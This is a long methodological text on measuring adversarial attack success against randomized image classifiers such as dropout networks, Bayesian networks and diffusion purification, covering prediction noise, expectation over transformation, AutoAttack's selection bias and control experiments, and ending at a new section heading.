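The product of the two Φ terms is close to zero except in a narrow band around m = 0. If the density is smooth there, f(0) can stand in for f(m). Substituting u = m√T/s turns the rest into (s/√T) · ∫ Φ(u)Φ(−u) du, and that last integral is 1/√π. Dividing by N gives the prediction variance of the success rate:

Var ≈ f(0) · s / (N · √(πT))

For example, if N = 1,000, s = 0.4 and 10% of the images have margins between −0.1 and 0.1, then f(0) = 0.5, and the standard deviation of the success rate is 0.60 percentage points with 10 passes, 0.34 with 100 and 0.19 with 1,000. Halving it takes 16 times as many passes.

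The repeated accuracies allow a rough test. The table below gives the standard deviation under attack as a fraction of its value at T = 1. The last column is the geometric mean over all six networks (the two with dropout and the four on FashionMNIST).

| Passes (T) | Predicted by T^(−1/4) | Predicted by T^(−1/2) | Dropout 0.3 | Dropout 0.6 | All six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
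| 10 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The individual ratios scatter widely, as expected with ten repeats for each standard deviation, and a ratio can easily be off by a factor of two. The average at T = 100 agrees with the slower rule and is far from the faster one. The clean rows for the same six networks give 0.33, though rounding makes that figure less reliable. An exact match would be partly luck, because the calculation is weakest at T = 1, where the band is wide and a single pass needn't be normally distributed. If Däubener and Fischer recomputed the attack each time, the results would also include some noise from the attack runs, which more scoring passes can't remove.

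A single run cannot show this pattern. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gardoș, 2026) reports the accuracy of a dropout network on 600 unattacked images at five values of T from 1 to 50. The accuracies, in order, are 98.17%, 97.67%, 98.50%, 98.17%, and 98.67%, a range of six images. Elsewhere the paper gives 96.50% for the same type of network at T = 20, ten images below the 98.17% in the series, without explanation.

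An evaluator who only wants a steadier figure should raise R and keep T fixed. Averaging R scorings does follow the square-root rule, so four times as many scorings halve the prediction noise. Raising T can also change the quantity being measured. In Däubener and Fischer's dropout networks, mean robust accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points between 1 and 100 passes, but in one of the FashionMNIST networks it rose by 3.3 points.

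### When the images share random draws

Everything above assumes that the model's random draws are independent across images. Standard dropout layers usually meet this assumption because they draw a separate mask for each image in a batch. But some Bayesian networks draw one set of weights and apply it to the whole batch. Draws are also shared when software resets its seed before every image, since every image then gets the same masks.

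A shared draw makes errors go together. If a mask happens to remove units that help the network recognise cats, many attacked cat pictures may fail in the same run. With Xᵢ as the 0-or-1 result for image i, the prediction variance of the success rate becomes:

Var = (1/N²) · [Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)]

The first sum has N terms and the second has N(N − 1). When we divide both by N², the first shrinks as the test set grows, but the second stays close to the average covariance between two images.

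Even a weak correlation of 0.01 between each pair of undecided images raises the standard deviation in the thousand-image example from 0.71 to 1.22 points. With 10,000 images of the same mix, the standard deviation would be 0.22 points if the draws were independent, but with the correlation it is 1.02. In the extreme case, all 200 undecided images in the thousand-image example flip together, and the success rate is either 60% or 80%.

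Wang has the same reservation about estimating noise from per-question results. When one seed affects all the questions, the formula gives the noise that separate draws would have produced, not the noise in the reported score. Fixing the seed can hide the problem completely, because reruns then show no noise even though another seed might have changed the score by several points.

Extra passes, however, reduce the noise faster when draws are shared. If a shared draw shifts all the margins by the same random amount, with standard deviation c/√T, the success rate moves by about f(0) times that amount. Its standard deviation is then about f(0)·c/√T, which falls tenfold between 1 and 100 passes. The values in the attacked rows in Däubener and Fischer fell only about threefold, so a smaller test set explains the large one-pass values better than shared draws alone, although both may contribute.

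An evaluator can check for shared draws by comparing the standard deviation of the R whole-run success rates with the value the per-image formula predicts. With 20 scorings, the measured value should be between about 0.7 and 1.3 times the prediction if the draws are independent, and a much larger value suggests correlation. The usual fix is to give every image its own draws. But if the deployed system shares draws across images, the correlation is part of its behaviour, and the evaluator has to estimate the noise from many whole runs, each with a new shared draw.

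## Running the attack so that randomness does not weaken it

Prediction noise moves a measured success rate up or down, and scoring the images more times averages it out. Randomness can also bias the rate downward by weakening the search for adversarial images. If each attack step follows a gradient that holds for only one dropout mask, the final images will be weak, and scoring them a thousand times only measures their low success rate more precisely. The model then looks more robust than it is. This also distorts comparisons between attacks, because an older attack run carelessly on a randomized model is an easy baseline to beat.

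### How the attack loses its direction

Däubener and Fischer worked out exactly when an attack computed with one set of masks fails against another, for a classifier whose class scores are linear functions of the image. For a wrong class c, let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the score of c, averaged over the draws used for scoring. If the unaltered image is classified correctly under both sets of draws, the attacked image keeps its correct class if and only if, for every wrong class:

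margin / (‖∇ margin‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖

Here ‖∇ margin‖ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the image, ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and α is the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The left side is the distance to the decision boundary along the attack's direction. If cos α is zero or negative, that distance is infinite, and no perturbation in that direction will produce class c.

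Suppose the margin is 0.3 and its gradient has length 2. The boundary is then 0.15 away by the shortest route. An attack with a limit of 0.3 can move twice that far, but it succeeds only if its direction is within 60 degrees of the shortest route (cos α > 0.5). At 70 degrees, the boundary is 0.44 away, so the attack fails.

Large angles are easy to get because images have so many dimensions. Two unrelated random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the gradient from one mask is mostly noise, it tells the attacker little about the gradient under another. Däubener and Fischer give no general formula for the expected angle, but a rough calculation is possible when the noise spreads over many dimensions. Let μ be the gradient averaged over all masks, and let ρ be the total variance of a one-mask gradient divided by ‖μ‖². An average over G masks has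 a squared length of about ‖μ‖²(1 + ρ/G), and only the part along μ helps on new masks. A step of fixed length therefore lowers the margin by about this fraction of what a step along μ would achieve:

1 / √(1 + ρ/G)

With ρ = 25, the fraction is 20% for one mask, 53% for 10 masks and 89% for 100.

The formula does not depend on T, the number of scoring passes. Däubener and Fischer reached the same conclusion through a different argument. More scoring passes reduce the angle but also shorten the averaged gradient, and the two effects cancel. Averaging more passes at scoring time therefore can't make up for a poor attack direction.

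Their experiments agree with the theory. They computed attack gradients from 1, 5, 10 and 100 draws, and robust accuracy fell as the number of draws rose. This held for the CIFAR-10 network with 60% dropout and for other kinds of random network, and also for PGD with 100 steps. On 100 FashionMNIST images, the share that satisfied the linear condition was close to the measured robust accuracy as long as the perturbations were small. (A second condition, for curved decision boundaries, proved too loose to be of much use.)

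The cosine rose with the number of draws but stayed below 1. Even an attacker who knows μ perfectly doesn't know which masks the model will draw next. Part of the measured robustness is therefore real, and the evaluator should remove only the part that comes from a poor estimate of μ.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy is to attack the average over the model's randomness. It is called expectation over transformation, or EOT, because its inventors used it for random transformations of the input, but it works equally well for dropout masks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied it to published defences. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

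∇ₓ E[f(x, ω)] = E[∇ₓ f(x, ω)] ≈ (1/G) Σ ∇ₓ f(x, ω_g), for g = 1, …, G

For a classifier with Monte Carlo dropout, a PGD attack with EOT goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation limit.
2. Draw G new masks and run the current image through the network once with each.
3. Average the G sets of class probabilities and compute the loss of that average.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, through all G passes.
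5. Take a step, and project the image back inside the limit.
6. Discard the masks and return to step 2.

Discarding the masks matters because an attack can overfit to a fixed set of random draws. One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the model had originally classified correctly. They considered a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations had overfitted to those few patterns. When they optimised over the full distribution of patterns instead, accuracy fell to 0.0%, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.031 (about 8/255).

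Athalye and colleagues also broke stochastic activation pruning, a defence that closely resembles dropout left on. It drops units at random with unequal probabilities, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0% at the same limit of 0.031. Lucky draws can't explain the drop, because accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

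In step 3 of the procedure, an evaluator can average the predictions and take the loss of the average, or compute a loss for each mask and average the losses. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends taking the loss of the average, because averaging the losses gives a weaker attack for the usual convex loss functions.

For example, suppose a two-class network assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.02 to the correct class under three masks. The average is 0.52, so the averaged prediction is still correct. If the attack averages the usual cross-entropy losses, each mask influences the step in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability for the correct class. The third mask then gets 69% of the weight, although the network already gives the wrong answer under it. If the attack uses the loss of the average, the weights are proportional to p(1 − p), and 78% goes to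 the second mask, where a small perturbation can still change the answer.

### Choosing the number of gradient samples

Athalye and colleagues found that ten gradients per step were enough against activation pruning, and Feng and colleagues used ten against Bayesian networks, including ones with Monte Carlo dropout. Däubener and Fischer used 100 for their main comparisons. The right number depends on how much the gradients differ between masks, which an evaluator can measure directly.

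An evaluator can draw two independent sets of G masks for the same image, average the gradient over each set, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Under the same approximations as before, this cosine is about 1/(1 + ρ/G), and its square root is the fraction of the possible effect that a step achieves. That fraction is about 90% at a cosine of 0.81 and about half at 0.25. Raising the cosine from 0.25 to 0.81 would take roughly 13 times as many masks. The measurement is worth repeating partway through the attack, since the gradients may be noisier near the decision boundary.

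This test is stricter than necessary for attacks with many steps. Each step uses new masks, so some of the error cancels across steps, and Däubener and Fischer note that a few samples per step may then be enough. The success rate is the final measure, and Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of attack steps and checking that it doesn't rise. The same test works for G, but an evaluator should run the two separately because more steps and more samples fix different problems. A rise means little unless it is larger than the noise in the success rate.

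Attacks being compared should use a similar total number of gradient computations. A new attack that uses 20 samples per step may beat an old one that uses a single sample by several points, even if the new idea contributes nothing. That gain is real because it will appear again on new draws, but the old attack could have achieved it too by using more samples.

### Testing the attack with the randomness fixed

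Too few gradient samples are only one reason for an attack to fail. It may also contain a programming error, and on a random model the two are hard to tell apart, since either one leaves robust accuracy high. Carlini and colleagues separate them by taking the randomness away:

1. Fix one random draw, such as a single dropout mask, and use it both to compute the gradients and to score the images.
2. Confirm that the attack succeeds. The model is now an ordinary deterministic network, so if the attack fails here, randomness isn't the cause and the attack probably has an error.
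3. Restore the randomness slowly and check that the success rate begins to fall.

With dropout, the third step can be done by sampling from two known masks, then ten, then a hundred, and finally all possible masks. The attack should average over the same set at each stage. If the success rate drops sharply with two masks, the code may still be using only one to compute the gradient. The success rate with a fixed mask is useful only as a check and should not be reported as the success rate against the deployed model, which draws new masks.

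Many dropout networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using statistics of the current batch during training and of the training data at test time. Switching the whole network to training mode turns dropout on, but it also makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. Feng and colleagues therefore advise freezing the normalisation layers and leaving only the random components active. They found that batch statistics had affected the predictions in one earlier study of dropout networks.

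Gradient-free attacks are a less helpful cross-check on randomised models. Evaluators often run one because, if it beats the gradient attack, something is probably wrong with the gradients. But according to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models were the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks failed, at least in 2019. If a gradient-free attack fails alongside a faulty gradient attack, the two failures can look like stronger evidence that the model is secure. Comparing PGD with a one-step attack is still informative, since the one-step attack should do worse.

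### The dispute over Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the expected gradient of a Bayesian neural network's loss is zero. If this were true of real networks, they would resist gradient attacks even when the attacker averaged over more samples, because the averaged gradient would approach zero.

The proof applies to a very large network trained to convergence on unlimited data. Real images occupy only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. In this limit, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so the loss is zero everywhere on the surface and can change only in directions that leave it. Carbone and colleagues showed that for each network with a given loss gradient away from the surface, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the prior favours neither,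 the two get equal weight and their gradients cancel.

They then tested networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Some were trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes closest to sampling from the true posterior, and others with variational inference. The attacks changed pixel values by up to 0.1 and averaged gradients over 250 posterior samples. The MNIST network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had 97.0% robust accuracy under PGD.

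In the same experiments, Carbone and colleagues also tried random noise, moving each pixel value up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. This reduced accuracy on that network to 85.0%, lower than either gradient attack did. The same happened in three of their four combinations of dataset and training method. They took this as evidence that vanishing gradients had made the gradient attacks ineffective. Athalye and colleagues had listed a similar sign that the gradients are misleading and the attack needs repair: random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If random noise can find errors within the perturbation limit, a better attack should find at least as many.

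Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three faults:

- The attack averaged the gradients of separate losses, when it should have used the loss of the average prediction.
- Very large network outputs caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to exactly zero for many images. The sign of zero is zero, so those pixels never moved.
- The code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns network outputs into probabilities, and a second application flattens them: with ten classes, a prediction of 100% becomes 23%. The loss then barely responds to changes in the image.

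After corrections, robust accuracy on MNIST was very different:

| Network | Attack | Carbone and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrected PGD attack also took 40 steps where the original took 15, so some of the drop in those rows may come from the longer search. But the extra steps can't explain the one-step results, where the fall from 96.0% to 11.62% is almost as large.

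Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, some with Monte Carlo dropout. They used ten samples per attack step and 100 per prediction. Leaving dropout on gave essentially no protection. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a dropout version of ResNet-18 kept 4.23% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 4.74% for the deterministic version. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, a small dropout network kept 0.52%.

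The critics don't dispute the theorem, and their results are compatible with it. Carbone and colleagues say that the limit is never reached in practice and that they know of no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is. They also point out that an attack based on signs can work with tiny gradients, provided the signs are still meaningful. The theorem concerns points on the data manifold, and an attack that starts at a random offset is already off it. The experiments were the evidence that real networks are close enough to the limit to be safe, but they no longer supported that conclusion once corrected. If a Monte Carlo dropout classifier seems far more robust than the same network with dropout off, the attack is the first thing to suspect.

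### Successive attacks on diffusion purification

Diffusion purification gives a longer record of how robustness estimates change as attacks improve. DiffPure reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Computing a gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

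Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint gradient with one from a shorter version of the purification process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps and fits in memory. Although this gradient is only approximate, it lowered robust accuracy under PGD with EOT to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using adjoint gradients. Both attacks averaged over the randomness, so the 27-point difference did not come from the number of samples. AutoAttack, a widely used package of several attacks, left 63.60% robust accuracy, partly because of how it selects its final images when the model is random.

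Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, computed exact gradients by storing only part of the calculation and recomputing the rest. They also isolated the effect of EOT by varying only the number of gradient samples.

| Attack on DiffPure | Steps | Gradient samples per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, adjoint gradients | 200 | 20 | 74.38% |
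| Lee and Kim, approximate gradients | 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues, exact gradients | 20 | 1 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues, exact gradients | 20 | 10 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, exact gradients | 200 | 20 | 48.93% |

Going from one sample to ten lowered robust accuracy by 13 points. The three other purification defences tested lost 12 to 13 points from the same change. These drops are far larger than both the prediction noise in any of the figures and the one- or two-point gains often claimed for new attacks.

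The strongest attacks in the two papers agree to within about two points, even though Lee and Kim tested 512 images, Liu and colleagues tested 1,024, and they computed the gradient differently. This agreement is some evidence that the attacks are close to the best this approach can achieve, but it is not proof. Attacks have kept improving, and Du and colleagues' 2026 attack beat the older DiffAttack by about ten points under single-pass scoring.

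Strong attacks take a lot of computing time, so evaluators are tempted to run weaker ones. Liu and colleagues needed about five hours on four graphics cards to test 1,024 small images with ten samples and 20 steps. Testing images of 224 by 224 pixels with 20 samples and 200 steps took about a week on eight much faster cards. An evaluator without that much computing time will get more reliable results from a strong attack on fewer images than from a weak attack on many. Testing fewer images makes the estimate noisier, but the evaluator can calculate that noise, unlike the error from a weak attack.

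### When the attacker knows the random draws

Even the strongest of these attacks leaves nearly half the images correctly classified, and researchers disagree about why. Lucas and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version of PGD on DiffPure and on a copy that reused the same random seed for every prediction. Robust accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% when the model alternated between two, and 88% with either three seeds or full randomness. Since the fixed-seed version kept about three quarters of the robustness, they concluded that most of it comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

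Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They built a version of DiffPure around a smaller diffusion model. This version adds random noise to the image at the start and more noise in each denoising step. They gave the attacker the exact noise that the model would use at scoring time.

| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| Only the starting noise | 45.41% |
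| Only the noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

When the attacker knows the noise, the model is effectively deterministic to them, and most of its robustness disappears. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence works mainly by hiding the best attack direction and is weak at removing perturbations.

Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component. If their seed fixed that noise and left the denoising steps random, their test resembles the second row of the table, where robust accuracy fell by less than two points. Their attack also seems to have been weak. They don't give a perturbation limit for this experiment, but at the usual 8/255, 88% would be almost twice the accuracy left by Lee and Kim's attack. The jump from 67% to 83% with just two seeds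 also suggests that the attack handled randomness poorly, since an attacker could average the gradients from both. Liu and colleagues give stronger evidence about where DiffPure's robustness comes from.

The robust accuracy of 16.80% applies only if the attacker can learn or predict the seed. Otherwise, 47.27% is the relevant estimate, though a better attack may still lower it. An attacker who can't see the draws has to find one perturbation that works on most of them, and such a perturbation may not exist. Liu and colleagues gave a one-step attack 128 known sets of noise to handle at once, and the loss rose much less than when the attack had to handle only one. The 30-point gap between the first and last rows is therefore not due only to using too few gradient samples.

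## Scoring on fresh draws and running controls

An attack usually produces many versions of each image and keeps one. A PGD attack with 20 steps produces 20 versions, and running it from five random starting points produces 100. If the attack software chooses which version to keep using the model's predictions, it will tend to keep one for which the random draw happened to favor the attack. Those predictions then overstate how well the kept version works, even if the attack averaged its gradients carefully.

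### How an attack selects lucky draws

Suppose a model misclassifies an image with probability 0.1 on each random draw, and an attack checks the prediction after each of 20 steps and stops at the first wrong answer. If the steps don't change that probability, the attack records a success on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of such images. But when the model classifies the saved images again with fresh draws, it is wrong only 10% of the time.

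The 88% would be a fair figure for an attacker who submits all 20 versions to the deployed system. But an attacker with full access to the network runs those checks on a private copy and submits only the final image. Stopping early can also leave that image weaker, because later steps might have raised its success probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

Keeping the best of several restarts has a similar effect. Suppose five restarts each produce a version with a 50% chance of success, and the software scores each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most successes. The winner's measured success rate will average about 63%, although its true rate is 50%.

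Saving only the successes is also a form of selection. In the thousand-image example, a single scoring records about 700 successes, from the 600 certain images and about 100 of the 200 undecided ones. If the evaluator rescores only those 700, about 650 succeed, because about half of the 100 undecided images now fail. Reporting 65% would understate the success rate, because the 100 undecided images that failed the first time would add about 50 successes if rescored, bringing the total back to about 700. The evaluator therefore has to rescore every image, including those on which the attack seemed to fail.

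### A fault in AutoAttack

AutoAttack has a version for randomized models, which runs two forms of PGD in turn and averages 20 gradient samples at each step. The DiffPure paper reports that this version sometimes left models with higher accuracy than the standard version did. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to how AutoAttack chooses its final images.

The program first classified each unaltered image once. If the answer was wrong, it counted the image as broken and never attacked it. After each attack, it classified the new version once. If that answer was wrong, it kept the new version and skipped any remaining attack. If every answer was correct, it saved the unaltered original.

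Suppose the model always classifies an unaltered image correctly, and each of the two attacks finds an altered version that the model misclassifies half the time. The program then has a 75% chance of counting the image as broken. But if the saved image is classified again, the model gets it wrong only 37.5% of the time, because a quarter of the time the saved image is the original. The correct figure for either attack is 50%, so the program's tally is too high, and rescoring its saved images gives a figure that is too low.

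Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced each single check with 20 in *AutoAttackFix*, a corrected copy of AutoAttack. It selects the version of an image that the model classifies correctly least often, and keeps attacking the image until the model gets it wrong in all 20 checks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, for DiffPure and two variants built on smaller diffusion models. DDPM adds noise at every denoising step, while DDIM adds it only at the start. The last column gives results for PGD with 20 steps and ten gradient samples.

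| Defence | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, repaired | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM version | 57.81% | 46.88% | 47.27% |
| DDIM version | 50.20% | 40.62% | 42.19% |

The repair lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 11 points. When the attack limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, the drops were 5.5, 0.6 and 6.5 points. (The last two PGD figures in the table come from the paper's main results. Its AutoAttack comparison gives 48.63% and 44.73%, but the same two numbers appear elsewhere in the paper as AutoAttack results for fine-tuned models, so they are probably a copying error.)

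Liu and colleagues don't say which predictions these accuracies come from, but they probably classified the saved images again. The original tally counts an image as correct only if it passes every check, and the chance of that can't exceed its chance of passing the hardest one. The original tally should therefore show lower accuracy than the repaired one, but the table shows higher accuracy. Classifying the saved images again would explain this, because it would make the original program look weak for the reason in the example.

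In *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, a request to add the repair to the official program, Buntender (2024) writes that a single check inflates the success rate and cuts off the search for better adversarial images. The request was still open in January 2025.

Sitawarin and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy using the standard version of AutoAttack with EOT added. Against their defence, which transforms each picture at random before classifying it, AutoAttack left 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An ordinary EOT attack left 70.79%, and their own attack left 6.34%. They point out that AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which suits only deterministic models. Stopping early may not explain the whole gap, but a package of several attacks should not do about 15 points worse than a single ordinary one.

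Researchers still use the random version of AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a new random defence under this version, but adversarial images made on a separate ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy further. The paper therefore doesn't treat the AutoAttack result as a worst case.

### Why the repaired choice still needs fresh draws

The repaired program chooses between versions of an image much better, but it still scores the chosen version on the same 20 checks it used to choose it. It stores the average of those checks for each image and reports the mean of the averages as robust accuracy. If two versions of an image both have a success probability of 0.5, the one that does better over 20 checks will show about 56% successes on average. With 200 such images out of 1,000, the reported success rate would be 71.3% when the true rate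 is 70%.

A bias of 1.3 points is as large as many claimed improvements. It also favours attacks that try more versions, because the best of ten results benefits more from luck than the best of two. In the table above, repaired AutoAttack beats PGD by 0.4 and 1.6 points on the two smaller defences. If those figures come from the program's own tally, selection alone could explain gaps of that size.

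Using more passes for each check doesn't solve the problem if the attack can repeat the check. Hill and colleagues confirm each apparent success with a 150-pass average, but a confirmed success ends the attack, so those passes are also part of the selection. The borderline image from the earlier example has an 11% chance of failing one such check, so an attack that triggers the check ten times has a 69% chance of recording a success. The paper's main evaluation used five restarts of 50 steps, which allows roughly 250 checks per image.

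The way around this is to use separate random draws for three stages:

1. Search: the attack computes its gradients with new masks at every step and saves one or more candidate versions of each image, such as the last version from each restart.
2. Selection: the evaluator scores each candidate several times with new masks, keeps the best one for each image, and discards the scores.
3. Scoring: the evaluator scores the kept version of every image R times, again with new masks. Only these results count toward the success rate.

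If no candidate fooled the model during selection, the evaluator should still keep the most promising one, such as the one with the highest average loss, instead of reverting to the original image.

Using few selection draws makes the evaluator more likely to pick the weaker candidate, but it doesn't bias the final figure. Suppose one candidate has a success probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. With one draw each, and ties broken at random, the evaluator picks the better candidate 60% of the time. With five draws each, this rises to 73%, and with 20, to about 90%. An attack that produces only one candidate per image can skip selection.

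Reusing a random seed can accidentally undo the separation between search and scoring draws. Attack code often sets a global seed at the start so that others can reproduce the run, and in common software that seed also controls the dropout masks. If the scoring code sets the same seed again, it may reuse masks from the search. To check, the evaluator can score the saved images under several other seeds and see whether the original seed gives an unusually high success rate.

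### Errors that need no attack

Fresh draws remove the luck of selection, but the model would have made some of the remaining errors without any attack. The simplest control is to score the unaltered images in the same way, with the same definition of success and the same number of passes T and scorings R.

Many evaluations try to remove these errors by attacking only images the model classifies correctly, although Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this. For a randomized model, one correct prediction is weak evidence that the model always classifies the image correctly. If the model is right about an image 90% of the time, the image will usually pass the filter, but the model will still misclassify it 10% of the time even if nobody alters it.

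Suppose the model always classifies 800 images correctly and classifies each of another 200 correctly 90% of the time. A filter that requires one correct prediction keeps about 980 images, and the model misclassifies about 18 of them at the next scoring. An attack that does nothing would therefore have a success rate of about 1.8%. Requiring ten correct predictions out of ten would keep only about 70 of the 200 unstable images, but the model would still misclassify each of those 10% of the time afterward.

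A second control replaces the attack's perturbation with a random one of the same size, like the noise that Carbone and colleagues tried. Any extra errors it causes come from the size of the change, because its direction is random. One random perturbation per image is enough if the evaluator chooses it before looking at any predictions.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a much larger random search, with 10,000 or more perturbations per image, to check whether the main attack has missed anything. On a deterministic model, any error that the search finds is real. But if a random model misclassifies an image once in 1,000 predictions, the search will almost certainly find an error even if no perturbation has any effect. The evaluator has to rescore each error on fresh draws before concluding that the main attack missed it.

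To test the whole procedure at once, the evaluator can run a sham attack, which replaces each gradient with a random direction and leaves the restarts, checks and selection rules in place. If the sham attack records many successes that disappear on fresh draws, the procedure is selecting lucky draws. (In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a language model to break its rules, resampling the answer to the unmodified prompt serves a similar purpose.)

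### Running the same attack twice

The evaluator also runs one attack twice from start to finish, changing only the random seeds, and compares the results as if they came from different attacks. This shows how much the results of two equally good attacks can differ, which the controls above do not.

Sitawarin and colleagues' results contain such a comparison, apparently by accident. They tested seven variants of their attack in two series, one varying the number of attack steps and the other the number of gradient samples. Both series include the setting of 200 steps and ten samples, so the paper gives two results for each variant at that setting. The two results differ by 0.15 to 2.16 points, and by 0.9 on average.

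Each result is an average over ten runs, with a 95% interval of less than ±0.6 points. Some of the gaps are far too large for those intervals to explain. In one series, the variant labelled LinBP left 70.57% accuracy and MB left 72.66%, which put LinBP clearly ahead. In the other series, LinBP left 72.73% and MB left 72.51%.

The ten runs evidently missed some of the variation. Perhaps they only rescored one finished set of images, which would leave out the variation between attack runs. The two series may also have used different random samples of 1,000 test images. Either way, an evaluator who trusted the intervals in the first series would have reported a two-point improvement that the second series doesn't support.

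Both runs must use the same number of steps, gradient samples and restarts as the attacks under comparison, and the same rule for choosing which run to report. Suppose a researcher tries five versions of a new attack, all exactly as good as the old one. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.87 points between runs, as in the earlier example with a random starting point, the best of the five will beat a single run of the old attack by 1.0 point on average.

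Rescoring the winner's saved images would remove about two thirds of that lead, the part due to prediction noise. The rest would remain because the winning run found slightly better images. Rerunning the winning version with a new seed would remove the whole lead on average. Tuning can also fit an attack to particular test images, so it is better to choose among the versions on one set of images and measure the winner on another.

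This control can also reveal bugs. If two runs with different seeds give identical results for every image, the code is probably resetting the seed.

### Turning dropout off

The last control is the same network with dropout off. Running the whole attack on it checks for faults in the attack, just as fixing a single mask does. The evaluator can also take the images made for the random model and classify them with dropout off. An error here can't come from a lucky mask, so this test helps separate images that the attack has pushed over the decision boundary from those that the network misclassifies only under some masks.

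The success rate with dropout off doesn't replace the success rate on the random model, because the deterministic network only approximates the average over masks. If a new attack's lead persists with dropout off, prediction noise can't explain it, although a lucky attack run still could. If the lead disappears, it may have been chance or may depend on the masks.

For defences that can't work without their noise, fixing the seed is the closest equivalent to removing it. Lucas and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing with a fixed seed and found that it made little difference once each prediction combined around five noisy copies of the input. They concluded that the robustness came from combining several predictions, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

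### Net effect on each image

The control results let the evaluator subtract the errors that the attack didn't cause. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model misclassifies attacked image i, and cᵢ the same probability for its control version. The net effect is:

net effect on image i = pᵢ − cᵢ

To estimate it, the evaluator takes the share of wrong answers over R scorings of the attacked image and subtracts the share for the control, using independent draws for the two. Four invented images show the possibilities:

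| Image | Control error (cᵢ) | Attacked error (pᵢ) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, and the attack always works | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Stable, and the attack brings it to the boundary | 2% | 50% | 48 points |
| Unstable, and the attack does nothing | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Unstable, and the attack happens to help the model | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

Counting every image that failed at least once would probably include all four as successes. Measuring the net effect avoids this. It also removes the need to filter for correctly classified images, since an image the model always misclassifies has a net effect of zero.

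When the control is the unaltered image, the average net effect equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy on the same images. For DiffPure, Liu and colleagues measured 89.26% clean accuracy and 55.96% robust accuracy under PGD, a net effect of 33.3 points. The error rate under attack was 44.0%, and the error rate without an attack was about a quarter of that, 10.7%. When the control is a random perturbation, the net effect measures only the gain from choosing the perturbation's direction.

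The estimate for a single image is rough. With ten scorings of each version, the third image in the table could easily show 20% errors under attack and none in the control. The opposite can also happen, so some estimates will be negative by chance, and the evaluator should leave them negative. Setting them to zero would bias the results upward, giving an image like the third an average net effect of about 5 points when the true value is zero.

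Subtracting the control matters most when comparing results across different models. Suppose that leaving dropout on raises the error rate from 44% to 47% under attack, but also from 5% to 9% on unaltered images. The attack looks three points more successful against the dropout model, but its net effect has fallen from 39 points to 38. When two attacks are compared on the same model and images, subtracting the control doesn't change the difference between them, because it is the same for both.

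## Comparing two attacks input by input

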